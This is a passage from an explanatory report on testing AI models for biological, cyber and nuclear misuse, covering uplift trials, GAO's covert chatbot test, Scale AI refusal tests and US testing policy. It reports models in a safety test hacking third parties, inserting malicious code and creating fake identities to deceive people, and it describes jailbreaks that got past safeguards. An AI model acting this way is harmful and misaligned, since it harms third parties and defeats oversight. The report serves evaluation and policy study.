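Hong and colleagues then split the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these steps, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the AI group than in the internet group. Using a statistical model to combine the results from all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this sort about 1.4 times as likely (95 per cent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). If the top of that range were correct, AI would raise the internet group's 6.6 per cent success rate to about 15 per cent.

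These pooled estimates deserve less weight than the main result, because the researchers turned to them after so few people had completed the core tasks. They had planned for 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to do so. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

### Why didn't the models help more?

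In their conversations with the models, participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For assembling DNA, they needed the models to analyse sequences and recommend specific materials, and the models often got these wrong. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but requested the correct materials at about the same rate.

Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This makes sense for skills such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Between weeks two and eight, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group, which had no access to the models, became more convinced that they would have helped. This difference is a good reason to be careful with surveys that ask how useful an AI would be for a dangerous task.

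Participants may also have failed to get the most out of the models. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image. But heavy users of the models were no more likely to succeed at growing cells than light users, so encouraging more use might not have changed much.

The trial is strong evidence that in mid-2025, high scores on biology benchmarks overstated how much AI helped novices in the laboratory. It offers little reassurance about the far more capable models of late 2026, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and simplified some of the tasks. A real attacker would face those extra obstacles but might have much longer than eight weeks. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell AI models, helped fund the work and had a seat on the advisory board, but had no authority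 over the design.

A second project, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), covered biology that people can do at a computer. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy worked through written and multiple-choice tests over two months. Another 47, with scientific backgrounds and some programming experience, did longer coding tasks, typically one each. The tests included the Virology Capabilities Test, which experts wrote to measure what models know. This design can help determine whether novices can get expert-level answers from a model, one of the doubts the laboratory trial raised. It can't show whether they could then carry out the work by hand.

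### Government tests of cyberattack ability

Cyberattack ability is easier to test realistically, because a model can carry out much of an attack itself. UK AISI has tracked models' progress on practice tasks graded by difficulty. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) cites UK AISI's finding that models completed 9 per cent of apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and 50 per cent two years later.

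According to The Next Web (2026), UK AISI assessed Anthropic's Mythos as substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had tested before. Anthropic tightly restricts access to Mythos because of its hacking ability. In earlier evaluations, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, including one in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

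These results compare models with earlier models, so they are good evidence that ability has risen quickly. They don't measure uplift, which would require comparing hackers who have the model with hackers who have only their usual tools. The difference matters in this field because hackers already have a lot of specialised software. A model that improves from 9 to 50 per cent on apprentice-level tasks could greatly expand what a beginner can do but add little for a professional who can already do all of them.

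In the United States, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards so that it could look for national-security risks. Results from these versions measure what the models can do, not how well the safeguards on customer products work.

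UK AISI also tests models with reduced safeguards, and in the summer of 2026 this produced results it had not been looking for. As the previous section mentioned, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during one test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) gives a fuller account, in which models from both companies took 19 actions to try to hack third parties. They tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to deceive people. The institute had given the models internet access, switched off the classifiers that block hacking, and not told the models to stay offline.

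An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the conditions "do not reflect ordinary use". That is a fair point about customers' chatbots, but it is less reassuring about what the models are able and willing to attempt without filters, as might happen if someone stole a model or a developer used it internally. Even as evidence about those cases, the 19 actions are hard to interpret, because the researchers were not sure when the models understood that they were acting in the real world and how far they believed they were in a fictional test.

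### Did Mythos break into classified systems?

At a Senate banking committee hearing on 11 June 2026, Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, described a test that the public has not seen. He said that the AI model Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours instead of weeks, and attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

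Later that month, a US official gave the Associated Press a more cautious account, published in KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official, who spoke anonymously, confirmed that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems. The official said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this didn't mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

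The quotation spread widely only after The Economist printed it on 14 June. According to Tom's Hardware, social media users turned it into a story that Anthropic's model had "hacked the NSA", and Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, publicly corrected them on 21 June. The incident was an authorised internal test. In SAN's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, Joshi warns against reading Warner's words literally. Joshi thought the result must have depended on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions, and regretted printing the quotation without caveats.

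Finding a flaw in a system doesn't always mean an attacker can break in, because the flaw may be unreachable from where the attacker would start, or another layer of defence may block its use. In the Eligible Receiver exercise of 1997, the red team clearly did break in. For Mythos, the senator's and the official's accounts differ on whether testers broke into systems or only found flaws, and the NSA has not published anything that would settle it. The safest conclusion is that Mythos, probably with other tools, helped authorised testers quickly find weaknesses in very well-protected systems.

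Even if Warner's version is accurate, he didn't explain what he was comparing "not in weeks but in hours" with. It could be the time that the NSA's own red team usually needs, or the phrase could just convey surprise. The relevant baseline might also be other AI models. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders told the Trump administration in a letter that month that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good at these tasks". They wanted the government to lift its restrictions on Anthropic's latest models, so they had a reason to play down how exceptional Mythos was. But many of them also said that they regularly used other models for security work, which gave them some basis for the comparison.

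### GAO's covert test

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for the US Congress, covertly tested public chatbots with their safeguards in place. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes tests of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, the four most-used platforms as of April that year. Senator Maggie Hassan requested the study, which GAO released on 18 November 2026.

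After consulting experts, GAO chose two attack scenarios. One used a homemade explosive device to cause mass casualties, and the other targeted the electrical grid to cause economic harm. Investigators randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and prompted them for information. The published results identify the platforms only by letter to conceal which product gave which responses.

All four platforms produced a plan that GAO judged sufficient to carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. Every platform's safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past them each time with common techniques.

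GAO worked out with experts which parts of the plans it could safely validate, then checked them through research, surveillance and interviews. The experts included the commander of a big-city bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). The checks turned up some mistakes. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one platform had put roads in the wrong place and that investigators noticed an obstruction at another site. Nobody could safely try out a whole plan, so "viable" is an expert judgement. That is still much better evidence than a judge model's rating of how dangerous an answer sounds.

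This is hard to dismiss as a test of safeguards, because the investigators used ordinary techniques on the same products that customers were using. The platforms detected enough to react, but the investigators still got their result. A suspended account would have delayed a real attacker and perhaps attracted attention.

The test can't provide a success rate for any platform, because ABC News reports that investigators ran it only once on each. Even if the four platforms were interchangeable, four successes in four attempts would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 47 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The results also couldn't be used to rank the platforms if GAO named them, because the platforms faced different scenarios. But one example is enough to show that a failure is possible, so the test did establish that each product could fail badly when a user persisted.

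### Where did "weeks or months" come from?

In the online summary of *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO also says that the platforms assembled information into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months", though it acknowledges that the information was not new. The main benefit to an attacker would therefore be the time saved. This makes the statement about speed a claim about uplift, which needs a baseline.

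The report's highlights give no basis for the "weeks or months" and describe no group that tried to produce the same plans without AI. The laboratory trial randomly assigned which people had AI, so the researchers could compare the two groups. GAO instead randomly assigned platforms to scenarios. This stopped the investigators from choosing a platform that they expected to do badly, but it provided no comparison without AI, because every plan came from a team with a chatbot.

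The figure may be an estimate by the experts GAO consulted, and it may well be right, but such estimates depend on how people count the time. If a planner without AI would need three weeks of full-time work, or about 120 hours, finishing in 12 hours would save 90% of the time. If the three weeks meant an hour each evening, the total would be 21 hours and the saving about 43%. GAO notes that the time needed could vary for many reasons, including the topic and the user's experience.

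GAO could have answered the question much better, at fairly little extra expense, by giving another team the same two scenarios with a search engine and no AI. It could then have recorded the hours each team took and asked the same experts to judge the plans without knowing how each was made. With two or three teams on each side, the result would have been rough, but it would at least have shown whether AI saved months or only a couple of days.

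Faster planning would also matter more for some attacks than for others. If most would-be attackers fail because they can't build a working device, saving them planning time changes little, though GAO thought that at least one platform had given information that could help with both construction and avoiding detection. If most lose interest during weeks of research, a chatbot that does the research in a day could be very dangerous. ABC News reports that, according to authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings, but it is much harder to know whether those attacks would have happened without it.

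### How the companies responded

None of the four companies seems to have denied that its product could fail in this way. Anthropic accepted that a tester who tries hard enough can extract harmful material from a chatbot. It said it took the finding seriously but could not verify GAO's results. GAO withheld specific results and model details from the public to prevent misuse. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request, so it is unclear what Anthropic would have needed to verify them.

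All four companies told GAO that they had strengthened their models or safeguards since the spring. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI referred to "the work that remains". SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each new model.

Google's point applies to almost any published test, since developers replace models faster than a government office can write a report. GAO tested the products of spring 2026, and its results may not hold for those of November. But no one can conclude that the newer versions are safer without testing them separately, and the companies had presumably tested the spring versions too before releasing them.

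Hassan, who was due to become chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January 2027, promised early hearings on AI risks and said that the threat was "no longer theoretical". GAO's evidence supports this with regard to safeguards. It less strongly supports a prediction that AI will make attacks more common or more deadly, which depends on how well the same attackers would do without AI.

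### Scale AI's test of refusals

Six days after GAO's report, Scale AI published results from a different kind of safeguard test. The company had sent 1,849 requests for help with cyberattacks to six models in September 2026. People wrote all the prompts, which covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Each prompt was a single message with no follow-up. A language model judged the answers, counting one as a violation if it was both meant for attack and specific enough to act on.

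Oathout and colleagues report that the worst performer, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), produced violations on 44 per cent of the prompts (roughly 810). Every closed model from a leading developer stayed under 16 per cent, and the best two stayed under 1 per cent (at most 18 prompts). Scale sells red-teaming to AI developers, businesses and public bodies, so it has an interest in persuading readers that models need such testing. That interest is a reason to treat the accompanying advice with some caution, but not to reject the numbers.

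The best models refused nearly all of Scale's prompts, but this is compatible with GAO's results. GAO's investigators could keep going for hours after a refusal, while Scale tried each prompt only once. Repeated attempts improve an attacker's odds, so a model with an excellent refusal rate can still comply when a user keeps trying. The two tests also covered different hazards and were run at different times.

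Scale's advice implies that its headline test was too easy on the models. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing a model the way attackers use it, as an agent that writes and runs code, and having cybersecurity experts judge what it builds. They also recommend scoring each conversation as a whole, because an attacker may split a job into pieces that look harmless. The headline test does none of this, since it uses single messages and an AI judge. But it is cheap to repeat on every new model, which would be difficult with a team of experts.

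For its full red-teaming work, Scale gives each conversation two scores. Graders first score how harmful the request is without looking at the answer, since a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. They then score how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. Working code leaves the user with less to do than an explanation, which they would still have to turn into code. The seriousness of a failure depends on both scores. For example, providing a working scanner, which is a program that looks for weaknesses, is a medium-level failure if the user wanted to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target.

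The second score, which Scale calls "capability uplift", is a grader's estimate of how useful one answer is. Nobody attempts the task without the model, so the score doesn't measure how much better a person does with it. An answer could get a high score even if a competent hacker could find everything in it within ten minutes. The score does help a developer decide which failures to fix first, which is Scale's main use for it.

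The scoring also penalises a model for refusing too much. Most people who ask a chatbot about computer security are developers, students or defenders, and they need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Testers therefore write four versions of a prompt on the same topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. GAO's test had no such check, so a chatbot that refused every question about electricity or chemistry would have done very well despite being nearly useless to an engineer.

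Oathout and colleagues also conclude from the open-weight model's 44 per cent that when a leading model refuses a harmless technical question, the developer who asked it loses out, while an attacker just moves to a more permissive model. This is persuasive for basic questions, which almost any model can answer well, but less so for difficult attacks, because the permissive model may be much less capable. Their own article contains a counterexample. Anthropic revealed in November 2025 that a hacking group backed by the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about thirty organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work. With a state's resources, the group could have used an open-weight model instead, but it evidently thought the closed one was worth the trouble.

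### What each design can show

A study needs a baseline to measure uplift, and it must test the deployed product to measure that product's safeguards. None of the tests below clearly met both conditions.

| Design | Comparison without AI | Version tested | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised laboratory trial (Hong and colleagues) | Yes, internet only | Public models without safety classifiers | Uplift for people like the participants, with the models of the time | Whether the public products' safeguards would have stopped them |
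| Government capability tests (UK AISI, CAISI) | None in the results above | Often a version with reduced safeguards | What a model can do, and how quickly that is changing | How much an attacker gains, and what a customer could obtain |
| Authorised test on an organisation's own systems (Mythos) | None made public | A restricted model, reportedly with other tools | That the systems have weaknesses | What an outsider without the same access and tools could do |
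| Covert test of public chatbots (GAO) | None described in the highlights | The deployed products, spring 2026 | That a persistent user could get past the safeguards | How often this would work, and how much time or skill the AI saved |
| Fixed set of harmful prompts (Oathout and colleagues) | None | Six models, one message at a time | How often each model complies with those prompts | Whether it resists a longer attempt, and whether its answers work |

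## What changes when a government runs the tests?

No AI developer could have tested Mythos on classified US systems without the government, because the test required access to those systems and permission to attack them. Governments can also contribute secret knowledge about weapons and adversaries, staff with clearance to use it, and secure facilities to test in. They can sometimes also use their legal powers to force a company to withdraw a model.

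Government testing has its own drawbacks. Officials may keep the questions, the scores or even the rules secret, so outsiders can't repeat the test or find its mistakes. They also choose what to test for according to government policy, which can change much faster than the hazards. These issues became a political dispute in the United States in 2026.

### Testing against nuclear secrets

A developer can hire virologists to check a model's answers about viruses, but the government can't just give the developer classified nuclear information to check answers against. One way round this is to have people who already have access to that information test the model. In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether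 AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA staff red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top-secret environment.

After a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, signs that a conversation may be about developing a nuclear weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Officials wrote the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it. Anthropic used it to build a classifier that monitors conversations with Claude.

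Checking the classifier was awkward because NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they used artificial data. Anthropic generated more than 300 test prompts (according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*) from examples that NNSA supplied. It ran the classifier on them, and NNSA checked whether the labels were right. They then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

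In this test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of the prompts must therefore have been harmful. If there were slightly more than 300 prompts, about 80 were harmless, and with no false alarms in a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Even a low false-alarm rate matters because real attempts are rare. Suppose one nuclear-related conversation in 10,000 is dangerous. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, which this test could easily have missed, would then produce about 100 false alarms for each real case.

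The classifier produced false alarms once Anthropic was running it on real conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing them. A further step that reviews several flagged conversations together identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was in use.

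Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and regards the whole effort as "security theater". AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* summarises the objection that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw any nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. Claude may well have seen none, but a model could also help by explaining or combining public information, and it takes someone with the secret knowledge to judge whether the combination is dangerous. NNSA could have made that judgement during its year of testing. Anthropic's account leaves out NNSA's conclusions, so outsiders have figures for how well the classifier works but none for the hazard it is meant to contain.

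### What CAISI and UK AISI get, and what they report back

CAISI and UK AISI have had unusually deep access to some models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the company gave them:

- early versions of its safeguards, before it put them into use;
- models with full protection, with none, and with various levels in between, including helpful-only versions;
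- internal documents on how the safeguards worked, their known weaknesses and exactly which requests they should block;
- the classifiers' scores, live, so that testers could see how close each attempt had come.

Both institutes tested the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before and after release, and were in daily contact with Anthropic at critical stages. They reported several universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that work on a wide range of harmful requests, as well as ways to hide instructions or disguise a request. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards rather than fix only that vulnerability. Government testers also built a program that improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it was effective.

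These findings are good evidence that such access helps testers find weaknesses. They are weak evidence of how often a real attacker would succeed, since an attacker wouldn't have the documents or the live scores. GAO's covert test was better for judging a real attacker's chances but worse for finding weaknesses, because its investigators used what any customer could use. The list of findings also comes from the company that received them, which could choose what to include.

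CAISI extended this work on 5 May 2026, when NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from across government can take part. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, so a policy change can alter what CAISI tests for even when its partners stay the same.

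The earlier agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The existence of the new agreements also became harder to confirm. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reports that a link to a page about them began returning an error and later redirected to CAISI's site. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately explained why.

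### The executive order of 2 June

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 made the hacking ability of AI models an urgent concern in Washington. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to complete two tasks.

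The government first had to develop a classified process for benchmarking "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the level of capability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA sets that level after consulting other officials. The government may share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The second task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The partners' early access is meant to help protect critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of such models.

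The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. They are also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government three days would still be taking part, although that would hardly be enough time to test a new model seriously. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, a draft had allowed up to 90 days before public release, and industry representatives objected that this would delay their products.

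Section 3 ends with a provision that it must not be read as authorising "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. The section does not mention CAISI, and it lists NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only among those the lead agencies must consult.

### Export controls and the pause in public reports

On 9 June, a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that the story relied on unnamed sources. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, took the report seriously enough to write to the White House about it on 26 June. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise and supported its role, but asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research where possible,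 because open findings help other researchers and AI companies.

On 12 June the Commerce Department went further and ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, and they stayed offline until 1 July.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the legal basis was doubtful. Commerce used its power to tell an individual company, by confidential letter, that it needs a licence to export something. But people who use Claude receive only its answers, not its code or parameters, and Commerce has generally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The department could reply that a foreign rival can train its own model on those answers (distillation). The essay finds this argument weak because the rules don't count a technology as released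 just because someone could potentially extract it.

The evidence behind the order was also unclear. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the decision followed no formal test or agreed threshold, and was apparently prompted by Amazon's report of a jailbreak. The classified benchmark wasn't due for another seven weeks. So the government used its strongest legal power before the test that might have justified it, and nobody outside could check whether the two models were more dangerous than others on the market.

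CAISI still publishes some results. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presented a joint evaluation of a new model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company. But if CAISI publishes its results on Chinese models and withholds those on American ones, readers will see the Chinese models' faults and have nothing to compare them with. That will give them a distorted picture, even if each report is accurate.

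Even the reports on Chinese models became narrower. The AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study whether those models censor answers or repeat Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results as appropriate. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wrote to the commerce secretary on 13 August about reports that CAISI had stopped publishing such findings. Khanna (2026) also pointed out that CAISI had lost two leaders in four months. The administration removed one after four days, and the next resigned after three months. An institute under that much political pressure may find it hard to keep its tests consistent enough to track progress over time.

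### The framework nobody could read

The White House says it finished the voluntary framework on 1 August, the day it was due. Stanciuc reported that it provides for cybersecurity assessments that companies can decline (*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). Officials met AI companies on 4 August to discuss it (Gioino, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, 2026). But MeriTalk noted that week that the administration had not disclosed what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

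Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued four government offices on 1 September to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies, and the legal authority for the framework. Eight days later, a coalition of advocacy groups sent the president a letter asking him to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers and whether participating companies can still share their models with foreign governments. The last point could affect UK AISI, which depends on such sharing. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

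### What a hacking benchmark leaves out

Under the order, hacking ability alone determines whether a model is covered. A model that could greatly help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold, so the framework would not call for a review. Other government tests might identify the risk, since CAISI's agreements refer to national-security risks in general and NNSA has examined nuclear risks, but those tests don't determine who gets a place in the 30-day review.

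This approach could make sense as a starting point. Models' hacking ability was rising quickly and is easier to measure than their ability to help with a weapon, and the government can use early access to fix its own systems. A model that is good at hacking may also be good at other dangerous tasks, so the benchmark might identify some of the models that are dangerous in other ways. It would still be a poor substitute for testing those tasks directly.

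A benchmark of ability also doesn't measure how a model uses that ability. The models that attacked real companies during tests in the summer of 2026 were a problem partly because they carried on when they should have stopped. Two models with identical scores on a set of hacking tasks could differ greatly in how reliably they stop when they should.

The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, which includes making models follow human values, towards protecting AI and computer systems from attack. Biden's 2023 order mentioned discriminatory outputs, but Section 3 of the new order doesn't cover bias, self-harm or bad advice to ordinary users. A later section discusses whether this focus crowds out work on other harms.

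The framework may have a gap even within computer security. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes it as applying to models whose developers don't release their code to the public. If so, it would leave out open-weight models, which developers cannot withdraw after release. A voluntary American scheme would struggle to get early access to Chinese models in any case.

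### How much needs to be secret?

A benchmark like this one is worth keeping classified because its tasks could reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about and which attacks it fears most. Published questions could also end up in a model's training data and make its scores unreliable. Companies are more likely to hand over an unreleased model if they trust the government to protect it, and the order requires confidentiality and safeguards against theft by insiders. But the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems gives attackers a tempting target.

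None of this explains why the framework should be secret too. The order describes the benchmarking process, but not the framework, as classified. A company's competitors and customers could learn how long a review lasts, who takes part and how to contest a decision without learning anything about how to attack a computer. Some passages may contain sensitive material, but the administration could remove those and publish the rest.

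Keeping the benchmark secret makes the results harder for outsiders to check, a problem officials can reduce but not eliminate. If the government announces that a model is not covered, an outsider can't tell whether the model is weak at hacking, the threshold is high or the testers failed to draw out what the model can do. A scoring mistake could last for years because the people most likely to notice it, such as academics and rival laboratories, will never see the questions.

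The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the order makes the NSA's director responsible for both setting the threshold and deciding whether a model meets it, with no outside check. The order explicitly gives the director only the first decision, and leaves developers to ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model has reached the threshold. In practice, the NSA would probably have the main say in both decisions because it administers the classified tests.

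The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, act as independent assessors. They already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision. This would be an improvement, because a second team could repeat a classified test and catch errors without making anything public. It would do less to guarantee independence from the government than from the companies, though, because the centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

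The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Early access to a powerful hacking model would be valuable to any bank or utility, and the order does not specify how to choose among them. NNSA's list of risk indicators is a useful precedent for partial openness, because officials kept the underlying secrets but put what a company needed to know in a form they could share.

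### Voluntary scheme or licence?

Supporters of a voluntary scheme argue that it already works. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have given the government models to test before release since 2024. It sees no need for a new law, and warns that whichever administration inherited a compulsory checkpoint would eventually use it as a political weapon. A voluntary scheme is also quicker to set up, because a mandatory one would need authority from an existing law or a new one from Congress, as Just Security points out.

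NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* supports the benchmark for nearly the opposite reason. It argues that a workable mandatory system would need a government test that can detect when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and that such a test is a stronger foundation than Biden's order provided. The strength of that foundation depends on how good the test is, which outsiders cannot judge.

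The critics doubt that the scheme is voluntary. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called it "voluntary in form" but noted how much official machinery it created. Adam Conner makes this case most fully, in the October article and in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 26 June, two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying that the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

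OpenAI did not say that anyone had threatened it, and the Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank with many other disagreements with this administration. It also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Still, the sequence of events supports Conner's main point. A company that has just watched a competitor lose two products has a strong reason to agree to a request, regardless of the order's disclaimer. The system differs from a formal licence mainly in lacking published criteria and a clear route of appeal, and both gaps make it worse for the companies.

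Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, raised a related problem in a letter on 3 August (U.S. Senate, 2026), which the Washington Examiner reported the next day in *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). They warned that American developers may be overcorrecting in response to a "black-box" process, and mentioned a model whose refusals hindered people investigating cyberattacks. The senators feared that customers would switch to Chinese models if American ones became unreliable or could suddenly become unavailable. They wanted Congress to put the testing framework into law.

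The dispute also affects the quality of the evidence. CAISI and UK AISI learned a great deal from Anthropic because the company gave them unprotected models and told them where its safeguards were weak. A developer will be less willing to do this if the same government might use the findings to withdraw its product. But a purely voluntary scheme lets a developer withhold the model that most needs testing. A law could reduce both problems by making the test compulsory and specifying in advance what happens if a model does badly. Warner has proposed a similar law, the Secure AI Development Act, which would require the most advanced models to go through a secure testing environment before deployment (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026).

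### Scope in the UK and the EU

UK AISI also relies on voluntary access, and ministers set its broad priorities. When they changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, they announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its scope is still wider than the US order's because it covers chemical and biological misuse as well as hacking. It also tests open-weight models. UK AISI publishes an outline of its cyber tests, which include short tasks at four levels of difficulty and longer attacks on simulated networks. Outsiders can't repeat the tests exactly from this outline, but they can form a reasonable idea of what a score means.

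In the European Union, legislation sets the scope. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, and it allows the European Commission to run its own evaluations. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Those who sign it must assess four risks in every case (CBRN weapons, cyberattack, loss of human control and harmful manipulation) and look for other serious risks. The rules are public and cover far more than hacking, but they leave most of the testing to developers, who lack the classified knowledge for which Anthropic needed NNSA.

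## What does it mean when a red team finds nothing?

One confirmed success proves that an AI system has a weakness. When a red team finds nothing, the system may be safe, but the testers may also have looked in the wrong places, stopped too early or failed to recognise a weakness when they saw it. Software engineers have the same problem. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, cites an argument that even a year of automated testing without finding a vulnerability gives no confidence that none exists.

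A developer often needs only a weaker claim, for example that the model gives harmful answers less often than a stated rate. Statistics can support claims like this, but the method and the amount of testing depend on the goal.

### One hazard: the rule of three

Suppose testers send a chatbot *n* requests for one kind of dangerous help, and each has the same unknown probability *p* of getting a harmful answer. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

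(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

If a red team makes n independent attempts and none produces a harmful answer, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean attempts, the bound is about 1 per cent, which allows up to 100,000 harmful answers in 10 million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 attempts can't show that. Lowering the bound to one in 10 million would take 30 million clean attempts.

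Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses similar arithmetic both to defend clean results and to criticise them. The table shows how likely a model is to complete a test without giving a harmful answer, depending on its true rate of harmful answers. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100.

| True rate of harmful answers | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
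|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
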